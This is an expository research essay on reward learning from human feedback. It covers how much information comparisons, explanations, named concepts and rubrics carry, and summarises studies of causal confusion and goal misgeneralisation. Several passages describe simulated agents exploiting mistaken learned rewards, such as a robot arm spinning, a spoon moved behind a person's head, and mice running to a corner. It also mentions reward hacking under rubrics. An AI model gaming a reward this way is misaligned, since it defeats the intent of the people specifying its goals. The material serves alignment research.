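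The choices carry less information than that in practice, because people disagree. In the larger set, which has 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people, even an ideal predictor could match only about two thirds of individual answers. If people gave the most common answer two times in three on every triplet and split the rest evenly, each choice would carry about a third of a bit. At four seconds per choice, one person would need more than two and a half years of full-time work to produce the larger set.

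Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used these 4.7 million choices to change how vision models organise images. One standard model placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. The researchers first learned a linear transformation of a pretrained model's features that made its odd-one-out choices more like people's. This "teacher" matched 61.7 per cent of human choices, close to the ceiling of 66.7 per cent. It then judged 10 million new triplets of photographs, and the researchers trained other vision models on its answers. Like a reward model's scores, these answers contain no new information about people, but they apply what the teacher had learned to many more images.

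The researchers then collected new human judgments to test the result. On triplets from broadly different categories, the original models matched people's majority choice 36 to 57 per cent of the time, and the retrained ones 66 to 69 per cent. The gains were smaller for fine distinctions within a category. The retrained models also improved at other tasks, which matters more for the question of reuse. When they learned new image categories from a single example of each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases.

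So people's choices can teach a model a way of grouping things that helps it on other tasks, even when the choices name no concept. The choices taught these models which similarities matter to people, but much of the content was already in the models. A linear transformation can stretch, shrink and recombine a model's existing features, but it can't add information about an image that the model never extracted.

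### What written criteria miss

If judgments contain concepts, how much of what they contain can people put into words? The study of 317 million judgments by Spangher and colleagues is the broadest attempt to measure this. It covers 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, such as whether a maintainer accepts a piece of code, whether a paper wins a prize, and how many votes a joke gets. For each task, the researchers built three predictors:

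- one that sees only the results of programs, such as whether a code change breaks a test that used to pass
- one that also sees how a language model scores the text on written criteria, such as "every inference warranted, no jumps"
- one trained on the texts and judgments themselves, with the criteria scores as extra input

The share of preference that words capture is then

$$\text{articulated share}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}}-0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{trained}}-0.5}$$

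For votes on short stories on Reddit, the criteria reached an AUC of 0.665 and the trained model 0.792, so the criteria achieved 57 per cent of the trained model's improvement over chance (an AUC of 0.5). This share leaves out what the trained model could not predict, such as noise and purely personal taste.

The figures by field fall into two groups, at least 85 per cent and 61 to 85 per cent, but individual tasks vary more than that:

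| Task | Share that written criteria capture |
|---|---|
| Code, depending on the task | 72–92% |
| Mathematics, depending on the task | 74–92% |
| Votes on Reddit jokes | about 85% |
| Paper prizes | 64% |
| Paper acceptance | 61% |
| Paper citations | 58% |
| Votes on Reddit stories | 57% |
| Editors' "best of" lists of stories | all of it |

The paper's summary places humour in the lower group, but elsewhere the paper calls it highly articulable. The second description is the better guide, because the figure for humour is at the very top of the lower group's range. Criteria such as "misdirection/reveal" accounted for much of this figure. Programs captured only 34 per cent of what the written criteria captured for humour, the lowest share of any field.

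An obvious objection is that the researchers may simply have missed some good criteria. They searched in rounds with four automatic methods, and estimated what was left with a technique that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If the last round raised the score by $G$, and a fraction $\mu$ of its proposals were new, the criteria still unfound should add at most about

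$$G\cdot\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

If the last round added 0.01 and one proposal in five was new, further searching should add no more than 0.0025. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 to 144 criteria raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated limit was 0.668. The researchers tested the bound at 30 earlier stopping points in seven of their searches, and the later gains stayed within it every time.

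The estimate assumes that searches tend to find the most useful criteria first, so it could miss a rare but valuable one. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study. Better wording of the criteria could raise the score by up to 0.05, and using a better language model to apply them could raise it by up to 0.031. These gains would noticeably narrow the gap of 0.127 but wouldn't close it.

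The trained model may also use cues unrelated to quality, such as the time of posting. As the researchers removed more of these cues from the story task, the model's score fell towards an estimated 0.73. If the criteria still scored 0.665, their share would be about 72 per cent instead of 57. A gap probably exists, but its size depends on which cues are considered irrelevant.

Two people then read 50 texts per task that scored much higher with the trained model than with the criteria. Many were clearly written, had a twist or were novel. Criteria could easily name these qualities, but they seem to lack an account of what counts as a good twist that is precise enough for a language model to apply. So naming a concept may not be enough to teach it, and judged examples can supply some of what the name leaves out.

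Relying on the written criteria loses some of what the trained model captures. When the two picked different papers as the most cited, the trained model's pick was right 4.4 times as often. For accepted answers to mathematics questions, it was right 1.4 times as often. The researchers also had both predictors rank sets of stories and answers, mostly written by language models. On average, the trained model's top choice stood at the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, but the criteria's top choice stood only at the 60th percentile of the trained model's. Selecting by the written criteria therefore loses more of the unwritten preference than selecting by the trained model loses of the written criteria, which is a risk when such criteria are used as rewards. Part of this asymmetry is built in, because the trained model uses the criteria scores along with other information, while the criteria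 predictor uses only the scores. No people judged these rankings, and the researchers didn't train a model on either predictor.

People made all these judgments for purposes other than giving feedback. A scientist who cites a paper isn't trying to teach anybody what a good paper is, and may be citing it to disagree. Citations partly measure attention, and a maintainer may reject good code because it doesn't fit the project's plans. These judgments do have one advantage over requested comparisons, in which people under observation tend to fall back on preferences they can state.

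A warehouse manager who marks clips gives deliberate feedback, usually with a particular rule in mind, and the marks reflect only one person's judgment. The gap between criteria and judgments tended to be wider when more people took part in each decision (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). A description in words may therefore capture more of what one manager wants than of what makes a story popular, although none of these studies measured that.

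## Rules that agree on every training case

A manager who has one clear rule in mind and never makes a mistake can still fail to teach it. If all the liquids in the warehouse clips come in blue containers, and nothing else does, the manager's rule against liquids near the electronics predicts the same marks as a rule against blue containers there, or a rule against only liquids in blue containers there. The manager's answers can eliminate the other 6,558 candidate rules, but they can't distinguish between these three.

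Bayes' rule shows why more answers don't help. For the liquid rule $L$, the blue rule $B$ and the manager's judgments $D$,

$$\frac{P(L\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid L)}{P(D\mid B)}\times\frac{P(L)}{P(B)}$$

Both rules make every judgment equally probable, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the ratio stays at its prior value. If the learner initially gave the liquid rule 8 per cent and the other two 1 per cent each, it ends up with 80, 10 and 10 per cent. Its remaining uncertainty is 0.92 bits, and more clips of the same kind won't reduce it. The small number of bits per answer is a different problem, which a teacher can overcome by giving more answers.

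The ambiguity does no harm if all the surviving rules lead to the same behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state this condition in general form. Let $f(R)$ be the data that unlimited feedback would provide if the true reward function were $R$, and let $g(R)$ be the policy that an agent would derive from $R$. The data are good enough if, for any two reward functions,

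$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

For example, adding the same constant to a reward model's scores for all responses to one prompt doesn't change the comparisons between those responses or which one is best. For the robot, the condition holds as long as every liquid in the building comes in a blue container, so it fails once a supplier delivers water in clear bottles.

### High accuracy and bad behaviour

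Two features rarely coincide perfectly in practice, but a strong correlation can be enough to mislead a learner. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task the researchers recorded 324 attempts, ranging from expert to random, and a program compared all 52,326 pairs using the true reward. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used it to train an agent.

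| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Agent's success with the learned reward | Agent's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Each reward model scored the bad behaviour higher than the behaviour of an agent trained on the true reward, so the agents did not fail because of too little training.

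The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast, because speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the recorded attempts. In Feeding, nearly every recorded spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned that moving the spoon further back was always better, so the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. New comparisons of similar attempts were unlikely to expose this mistake, since few if any of those attempts showed a spoon behind the head.

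These cases fit the Bayesian argument only partly. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant features from Reacher's input, the behaviour improved drastically, but accuracy on new comparisons also rose slightly, so the comparisons must have contained some evidence against spinning. In Feeding, success rose from 6 per cent with 780 comparisons to 44 per cent with 7,140 and 60 per cent with 52,326. In Itch Scratching, adding comparisons never raised success to 2 per cent, but a ready-made input feature that indicated whether the robot had just scratched the itch did help. Even the 52,326 comparisons held less information than their number suggests, because a single ranking of the 324 attempts determines every comparison and carries at most about 2,240 bits.

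Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested a case much closer to the warehouse problem. A simulated robot must handle the larger of two cubes, and within each task the larger cube always has the same colour during training. A reward model trained on images of the picking task was right on 83 per cent of new pairs with the usual colours. When the researchers swapped the colours, it was right on only 17 per cent, so it had mostly learned colour. In a version without images, raising the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 improved ordinary preference learning only marginally.

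They then attached a reason, "the cube is larger", to each comparison. Their method splits the reward model's representation of an attempt into a part that lines up with the embedding of the reason and a part that doesn't, and trains the model to account for the preference using the first part. With two tasks, reasons raised accuracy on picking after the colour swap from 17 to 71 per cent. With four tasks, accuracy was 96 per cent with reasons and 53 per cent without. The rise from 17 to 53 per cent without reasons was probably because the larger cube was red in two of the four tasks and blue in the other two. A program supplied all the reasons, so the experiment didn't test how well people's own reasons would work.

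### The prior decides what the labels leave open

When the labels don't determine an answer, the learner still has to give one. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They trained each copy five times on the same judgments, which gave 25 reward models per task. The models' accuracy on new judgments differed by only about a percentage point. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time, both for summaries and for an assistant's replies.

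Reward models can also differ in values because they were built on different base models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. A model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. The researchers traced this difference to the word probabilities of the pretrained models, and it was surprisingly durable when they varied the source and amount of preference data.

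A prior can be right. A robot built on a language model would probably guess that the manager cares about liquids rather than the colour blue, but if that guess were wrong, the manager's feedback would not show it. Reward models for language models have the same problem with less obvious features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives response length and style as examples of features that such a model can learn to reward instead of quality.

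### Agents that learned to predict explanations

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, tested whether explanations can teach agents what rewards alone do not. Their agents had to find the odd one out among four objects, which differed in colour, texture, position and either shape or size. One object was unique in one respect, such as being the only green one. The other features came in pairs, such as two triangles and two pentagons, so the agent had to compare all four objects. It earned a reward for choosing correctly.

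During training, a program also produced short explanations. Some described the relevant properties of the object in front of the agent. Others came after the choice and named the features that made it right or wrong. The agent had to predict these explanations as an extra output alongside its actions and didn't receive them as input. Training adjusted the network to make the predictions more accurate. The tests included no explanations.

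In a two-dimensional version, agents trained with explanations chose correctly 91 per cent of the time, and agents trained without them 62 per cent. In a three-dimensional version, where the agent often has to remember objects that are out of view, the figures were 93 and 30 per cent. Guessing gives about 25 per cent. In the two-dimensional version, agents trained without explanations had learned to use position, and to some extent colour, but hardly ever shape or texture.

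In another experiment, the target was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so during training an agent could follow any of the three and earn the same rewards. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Without explanations, agents chose by colour 55 per cent of the time, by shape 24 per cent and by texture 15 per cent. Agents whose explanations had mentioned only one of these features chose by that feature 96 per cent of the time for colour, 88 per cent for shape and 86 per cent for texture.

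The same reward signal led to three different rules, depending on the words that went with it. Predicting words about texture made the network represent texture well, and the part of the network that chose actions then used that representation. The agents weren't working out what a teacher meant, because nothing connected the explanations to the reward. A teacher who mentioned texture by mistake would presumably have produced an agent that followed texture.

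The explanation helps only if the robot has met the word or the property elsewhere. In the experiment, the target was always unique in all three respects, but particular colours and shapes appeared in different combinations from one episode to the next, so the agent could learn to tell colour from shape. The warehouse robot has seen liquids only in blue containers, so if it learns the word "liquid" from the same clips, it could just as well take the word to mean blue.

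In the third experiment the agent had to discover the relevant feature by experimenting. A single feature (colour, shape or texture) determined the reward in all four trials of an episode, and this feature changed from episode to episode. In the first three trials no object was unique, but the agent had a magic wand that could change one feature of one object. In easy episodes all the objects were alike, so the agent could change one object's colour, pick it up and see whether it earned a reward. In hard episodes the features came in pairs, so changing one object made its former partner unique, and the agent had to pick up the partner instead. On the final trial the wand no longer worked, a different object was unique in each feature, and the right choice earned ten times as much as in the earlier trials.

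Agents trained with explanations got the final trial right 97 per cent of the time in easy episodes and 91 per cent in hard ones. Agents trained without them stayed at about 24 and 25 per cent. Once trained, the successful agents learned from rewards alone, so in this case the explanations had taught them how to get information out of rewards. Identifying the right feature out of three takes 1.6 bits of information, and two well-planned trials are enough, because if neither colour nor shape earns a reward, the feature must be texture.

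### Why predicting worked better than reading

Lampinen and colleagues also tried giving agents the explanations as input. This didn't help, and it made results worse when the agents also had to predict the same explanations, probably because they could copy each explanation from input to output without learning anything about the objects. An agent can also ignore an input, but it can't ignore a prediction target in the same way, since every wrong prediction changes the network. To predict that an object is the only green one, the network has to represent the colours of all four objects and compare them, which is most of what it needs to solve the task. The agents' predictions improved well before their choices did, which fits this account.

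The amount of extra training signal doesn't explain the benefit. In the two-dimensional version, all the agents in the main comparison also had to reconstruct the image in front of them, which provides far more information than a sentence. Those without explanations still did badly. Explanations chosen at random from other rooms were useless. When the explanations fitted the room but not the agent's behaviour, agents learned the basic task more slowly and didn't learn at all in the experiments with the wand.

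The results have limits. A program that always had access to the right answer wrote the explanations, and the reward came from the environment, not from a person's judgment. The agents started with no knowledge of language and needed many repetitions of similar sentences, whereas a person can learn from a single sentence. Most comparisons use two to five training runs. The paper also counts descriptions of relevant properties as explanations, so part of the benefit may come from naming the right features rather than explaining why they matter.

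Lampinen and colleagues say that the tasks could in principle be learned from reward alone. That is true of finding the odd one out and of using the wand, where explanations made a hard search much easier. When only position and colour mattered, agents without explanations learned just as fast. But in the confounded experiment, reward alone can't teach an agent whether to choose by colour, shape or texture, because all three earn the same reward in training, however long it lasts.

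### Separating the rules with contrasting cases

The manager doesn't need to explain anything if the right clips come up. If a clear bottle of water near the electronics gets a bad mark, only the liquid rule fits. If it gets a good mark, the mark for a blue box of screws rules out one of the other two rules.

A learner can look for such clips itself by asking about cases where its remaining candidate rules disagree. This works only if the right rule is still among the candidates and some case separates it from the others. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tested learners that could ask only about existing recordings. In some of their tasks, an agent walks to a goal with a glass of water, which ripples as the agent moves. The agent stops at the goal in successful recordings, so calm water predicts success, even though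 standing still anywhere would calm the water. Two standard ways of choosing informative pairs of recordings were often no better than ordinary preference learning. A method that ranks all the selected recordings had the highest average score in five of six tasks, but each task had only five runs, so the evidence for it is modest.

Agents still behaved badly when Tien and colleagues added comparisons that included the agents' latest attempts, even though a teacher would object as soon as the spoon went behind the head. The test, which they describe as preliminary, ran for 50 rounds, with ten new attempts in each. The system in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) instead makes up behaviours for people to judge, including those that the current reward model rates highest, so that people can catch a mistaken reward before an agent pursues it.

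Sometimes nothing the robot does can distinguish the rules. If the building contains no liquid outside a blue container, no route can show which rule is right, and somebody has to change what is in the building. The method in *CRED* (2026) therefore designs the robot's surroundings as well as its movements when it prepares a comparison. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, keep the robot's movement fixed and let a person move the objects. In their example, the robot should avoid a laptop that has a harmless cup next to it. None of their models learned from corrections to the robot's path that the laptop mattered and the cup didn't. One of the models did learn this when the corrections moved the laptop and left the cup where it was. The researchers made these corrections themselves and have not yet tested how other people would use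 the method.

An agent that learns by trial and error may need more than a few contrasting cases to learn the intended rule. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), a simulated mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses reward only when the cheese is elsewhere. If that happens in 1 per cent of its training mazes, its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most 1 per cent of the maximum, and training may never correct so small a loss. In the experiments, ordinary training produced corner-seeking mice until about 10 per cent of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a similar task with a dish in place of the corner, 1 per cent of contrasting cases was enough to prevent the equivalent mistake.

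Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents against an adversary, a program that favours mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. Every version of the adversary prevented the mistake in the corner task when 1 per cent of the mazes were contrasting ones. The strongest version worked in all three tasks even at 0.001 per cent. No one had to specify that corners or dishes mattered. But the adversary needs a correct reward for the unusual mazes, and a warehouse robot has only the manager's judgments. A reward model trained on clips of blue containers can't be used to measure what the robot loses by ignoring clear bottles, so a person still has to judge those cases.

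That person may never think of colour, because it is irrelevant to someone worried about spills. One precaution is to vary every feature at random. If a coin toss decides whether each container is blue, the colour will match "liquid" in all ten clips about once in a thousand times. Even with 29 irrelevant features varied this way, the chance that at least one matches in all ten clips is below 3 per cent. The experimenter doesn't have to guess which feature will cause trouble, but does have to know which features there are and be able to vary them. That is easy with containers, but much harder with everything a camera might pick up, such as the light at the time of day when liquids arrive.

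A robot may also be able to work out which features its teacher has neglected. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) infers this from a person's demonstrations, then shows the person pairs of movements that differ in the neglected feature and asks them to focus on it. Twelve people answered ten such questions per task about a robot carrying coffee near a laptop and a person, but in this study the researchers told the robot which feature was neglected. Choosing the pairs this way and naming the feature each brought the learned reward significantly closer to the true one, and the two worked best together. The method also assumes a list of candidate features, so the robot can't ask about one that isn't on it.

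## Feedback about named concepts

A manager who notices the robot avoiding blue containers could tell it that liquids matter and colours don't. Concept-level feedback like this names the property to change or avoid. The robot can use this feedback only if it connects the word "liquid" with the right things in its camera images. Researchers call this connection grounding, and it accounts for most of the effort and risk.

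Kambhampati and colleagues argue that an agent should share a vocabulary with people for taking advice and explaining its decisions, whatever representations it uses internally. The words have to come from people, because the abstractions a machine forms for its own efficiency may not match human ones. Without shared words, people and agents can exchange only raw material such as images and motion clips, which Kambhampati and colleagues think takes intolerable mental effort in complex tasks. They note that people coin terms even for mostly tacit skills, such as moves in basketball.

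### Effort and information

Their complaint that clip comparisons are "wildly cumbersome" for explicit knowledge is about effort, whereas Turing's doubt was about information. Comparisons can convey enough information and still take a lot of effort. Thirteen well-chosen answers identify the warehouse rule in about a minute, at five seconds each. But if the robot shows random pairs and seldom breaks the rule, the manager may need about 640 choices and nearly an hour to teach a rule that takes a few seconds to say aloud.

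Naming a concept also provides information, which we can count in the same way. Suppose the manager says only that two features matter, whether the load is a liquid and whether the route passes the electronics shelf. The rule may require or forbid each of these, and the other six features don't matter, so 6,561 candidate rules shrink to 4. The names supply about 10.7 bits and leave 2 bits of uncertainty. If the manager gives the names while marking as bad a clip of a liquid passing the shelf, the rule must require both features and no uncertainty remains. The bad mark alone supplies 4.7 bits, and the names supply the other 8.

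A robot that asks good questions can get eight bits from only eight yes-or-no answers, so the names save it a modest number of questions in this small example. The saving grows with the number of features. With thirty features, two names cut about 200 trillion candidate rules to the same four. If the robot already knows the word, a name can also distinguish between rules that agree on every training case, such as the liquid rule and the blue rule.

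### Asking for more or less of an attribute

Many preferences are partly explicit. The owner of a household robot may want it to walk more softly at night, without being able to define a natural walk. Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022), in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, let the user name the attribute and the direction of change, and leave the rest to a learned model. Their main method has four steps:

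1. The agent's developers rank recorded clips by each attribute, for example from the heaviest walk to the softest.
2. A network learns to measure the strength of each attribute from these rankings.
3. A second network learns a reward function that takes a list of target strengths as input. It needs no further human labels, because a program can work out which of two clips comes closer to a given target.
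4. The user watches the agent and asks for more or less of an attribute. The system starts halfway between the lowest and highest strengths in the recordings, and each answer rules out half of the remaining range.

The second step fits Bradley and Terry's formula to the rankings, but the network also receives a numerical code for the attribute. The formula therefore gives the probability that the attribute is stronger in the first clip, rather than that a person prefers that clip. A clip's total score is the strength of the attribute in it.

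A second method learns to make the smallest noticeable change in one attribute while leaving the others alone, without measuring how strong each attribute is. This makes it easier to add attributes, but the developers have to find pairs of clips that differ by exactly this kind of change.

Guan and colleagues tested both methods on four simulated tasks with 20 target behaviours each. A program simulated the user and stopped after 500 rounds of feedback if the agent had not reached the target. The table shows the share of targets reached and the average number of rounds in successful attempts. The ranges cover the results for two ways of representing the attributes.

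| Task | Target strengths | Small changes | Comparing clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car changing lanes | 95–100%, 3–4 rounds | 70–90%, 6–7 rounds | 100%, 162 rounds |
| Arm lifting an object | 100%, about 3 | 70–80%, 11–12 | 60%, 160 |
| Snake moving forward | 80–85%, 4–6 | 55–60%, 4–6 | 5%, no average |
| Two-legged walker | 95–100%, about 4 | 90–95%, about 5 | 100%, 85 |

The small amount of information in each comparison can't explain this large difference. The test for success divided each attribute into roughly five to ten bands, so a task with two attributes had only 25 to 100 distinguishable targets. Five to seven perfect yes/no answers could pick out any of them. The learner that compared clips needed 85 to 162 because it had no information that the user's wishes varied along those two attributes. With the same attribute scores, it could have shown two clips that differed only in step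 size, and a choice between them would have provided as much information as a request for longer steps. Guan and colleagues didn't test this, so their results are better evidence for the value of already having the right concepts than for the value of feedback that names them.

Control was also fairly coarse. With bands five to ten times narrower, the target-strength method reached 55 to 80 per cent of targets using its simpler attribute codes, while clip comparisons reached 5 to 35 per cent. Both attribute methods had trouble with extreme behaviour. In one failure, raising the target for step size didn't lengthen the walker's steps, and the search got stuck.

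No people took part. The program measured softness by the speed of the feet and how fast they landed, and the training rankings used the same measure, so the simulated user and the agent could not differ on what "soft" meant. A person trying to sleep might care more about noise.

Guan and colleagues also tried replacing the rankings with a network that discovers attributes in unlabelled clips. The network grouped similar movements together but didn't order them in a way that made sense to people. The test was preliminary and covered only one method, but the result fits the argument that a useful vocabulary has to come from people.

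### Teaching the agent a missing concept

The user may also want something the agent has no word for. Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022), in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, built a system called PRESCA for this case. They tested it in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where the agent has to deliver a ladder. The agent can build one from a plank, or enter a storage area, pick up a broken ladder and repair it. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area, but the agent sees only images and has no concept of a storage area.

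To learn to recognise the storage area, PRESCA needs examples of the agent inside and outside it, but random exploration may seldom take the agent inside. The user therefore tells PRESCA how the new concept relates to one it already has. For example, if PRESCA can recognise when the agent is holding a broken ladder, the user can tell it that the agent must be in the storage area to pick one up. The agent then explores until it gets a broken ladder, and PRESCA treats the state just before as a probable example of being inside. Short random walks from that state produce more candidates, while states picked at random supply probable counterexamples. The user labels all these states, and a network trained on the labels learns to recognise the storage area. The agent then trains with a penalty for every state that the network classifies as inside the storage area.

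This took 303 labels, close to the researchers' minimum of 100 positive and 200 negative examples. When the nearest known concept was one or two links further down the causal chain, PRESCA also had to learn the concepts in between. The user then gave 381 or 382 labels and drew boxes around the relevant part of 15 or 30 images, which let the system label similar images itself. Without the boxes, the same tasks took 527 and 689 labels.

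In every setting, the trained agent delivered the ladder and avoided the storage area on all ten maps. The researchers made sure that an agent without PRESCA would always enter the storage area by adding a reward for picking up the broken ladder. The user was a program that never made a mistake. Soni and colleagues argue that comparing clips would have taken much more feedback, but they didn't test this, so we can't tell from the experiment how much effort PRESCA saves.

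If the user only wants to keep the agent out of the storage area, answering "is the agent inside?" amounts to marking a state good or bad. PRESCA taught the concept with at most 303 bits of yes/no feedback, the kind of teaching that Turing doubted. But the user answered questions about the concept separately from the task, so they didn't have to judge how well the agent handled ladders. The causal hint also spared them a long search for rare examples. Without the hint, if one state in twenty were inside, finding 100 positive examples by labelling random states would take about 2,000 labels.

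### When grounding pays for itself

The count of four remaining warehouse rules left out the labels needed to teach the robot to recognise a liquid and the electronics shelf. If each took as many labels as the storage area, the manager would give about 600 labels before the robot could use the two names. A robot that learns from good/bad marks alone also has to find out from its images what a liquid is, and its only evidence is marks that depend on everything else the manager cares about as well.

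Whether to pay for grounding in advance depends on how often people will use the concept. If grounding takes $G$ judgments, and each user then gives $m$ judgments instead of $n$, it pays for itself after

$$\frac{G}{n-m}$$

users. Guan and colleagues needed about 200 ranked clips to teach two attributes. If somebody scored each clip once per attribute, that would be 400 judgments. A user of the walker saves about 81 rounds of feedback and a passenger in the car about 158, so the investment would pay off by the fifth user or the third passenger. Ranking 200 clips through pairwise comparisons is much more work, at least 1,245 comparisons per attribute. The break-even points would then be 31 users and 16 passengers. This is a rough estimate, since it treats every judgment as equally tiring and a full ranking may be unnecessary.

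A car maker with thousands of customers would easily recover the cost, but a single manager with a single rule might not. Guan and colleagues showed a limited kind of reuse, because one trained model served all 20 targets in a task, but they didn't test whether a concept of softness learned on the walker would help the arm. PRESCA keeps each new concept for later users, but the experiment had only one.

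Developers can often avoid collecting new examples of a concept by using a system that already recognises it. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend ready-made detectors for everyday objects, since people mostly agree on what everyday words mean. Their group's EXPAND system uses such detectors. Specialised words still need their own examples. For feedback on text, a language model can usually apply words like "concise" without further training, although it sometimes makes mistakes.

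### Asking which feature mattered

When the agent already has named features, it can ask about them directly. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two ways of driving a simulated car and asked which they preferred and which feature was most responsible. The seven features included speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. The learner interprets the second answer with the formula

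$$P(f \mid \theta, q) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\theta_f\,|\Delta\Phi_f|)}{\sum_i \exp(\beta\,\theta_i\,|\Delta\Phi_i|)}$$

$\Delta\Phi_f$ is the difference between the two drives in feature $f$, $\theta_f$ is the weight the person gives that feature, and $\beta$ reflects how reliably they answer question $q$. A person is thus most likely to name a feature that they care about and that differs a lot between the drives. Naming one of seven features adds at most 2.8 bits of information to the one bit from the choice.

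Ten students answered 20 questions of each type, with and without the question about features. They then saw the two resulting driving styles in new situations and chose the one learned with feature questions 74 per cent of the time. In a small pilot study, people's choices between drives were also more reliable when they came with a feature question. The researchers estimated that people would choose a drive with a one-point advantage 83 per cent of the time without the feature question and over 99 per cent of the time with it. Part of the reason may be that the system picked pairs that differed in only a few features, which made them easier to compare, so the better driving may not be due entirely to naming the features.

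In simulations, letting people answer "I don't know" about the feature helped. But when Basu and colleagues had the system take such answers into account when choosing its questions, it did about as badly as if it had never asked about features. They hadn't expected this and suspect that their way of choosing questions doesn't work well with that model of the user.

A learner can also use what people leave out. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, assume that a feature the teacher doesn't mention made no difference. If a manager prefers one clip to another and mentions only the liquid and the shelf, the learner can swap the other six features between the clips in any combination and keep the same preference. If the clips differ in all six, one comparison becomes 64. The 63 extra comparisons all depend on that one assumption. Half of the 64 versions have the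 lids swapped, so if the manager also cares about lids but forgot to say so, some of those versions may have the wrong preference.

The researchers tested the idea with 36 people in a game about picking mushrooms, with 12 people for each way of giving feedback. Mushrooms had six features, such as colour and smell. Combining choices, feature-by-feature preferences and descriptions produced more accurate learned rewards than choices alone, especially when few features mattered. People who gave descriptions didn't report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than those who only made choices, but with such small groups the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. People who compared every feature without giving a description did take longer and were more frustrated. The researchers also gave participants the reward functions to work from, so participants knew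 exactly which features mattered. People don't always know this about their own preferences.

Both methods assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features, and the warehouse rule doesn't fit that form. Carrying a liquid elsewhere is fine, and so is carrying a box of screws past the shelf. But a weighted sum that penalises carrying a liquid past the shelf has to penalise at least one of the two features by itself. The designer can solve this by adding "liquid near the shelf" as a separate feature, if somebody realises it is missing.

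### Criteria that end up as one number

For language models, concept-level feedback often takes the form of a rubric, a list of written criteria like an examiner's marking scheme. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, and another model checks an answer against them. One version of the reward is

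$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight.

On a test of medical conversations marked by physicians' criteria, a model trained on a judge's plain score from one to ten reached 23.9 per cent, and one trained with rubrics written without a reference answer reached 32.0. The plain score gave 31.7 per cent when the judge could compare each response with a reference answer, and rubrics based on reference answers gave 35.9. Rubrics therefore added about eight points without a reference answer and four with one. Rubrics written by people did about as well as those based on reference answers, at 34.8 per cent. In a separate experiment, a fixed list of generic criteria such as "response is concise" did worse than criteria written for each question.

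The model in training receives only the total, not which criteria it failed. Ten yes/no verdicts can carry 10 bits, but if the criteria have equal weight, the total has only eleven possible values and carries at most 3.5 bits. In the version that Gunjal and colleagues found best, the judge reads the criteria and gives a single score, without separate verdicts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar sum that also includes criteria for undesirable properties. In all these cases, people or models use named concepts to work out the reward, but the learner receives ordinary evaluative feedback. That feedback may be better, since a judge with a checklist is less likely to reward something irrelevant. Over many attempts, the learner can still find out which properties raise its score.

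Some designs keep the criteria separate for longer. The rubric survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes one method that assigns each criterion's verdict to the reasoning step responsible for it, and another that finds the individual tokens the verdict concerns. The criteria can also come from comparisons. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses pairwise preferences to train a model that writes rubrics and a model that judges by them. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has its judge compare two answers under criteria adapted to the case, rather than score each answer against a fixed list.

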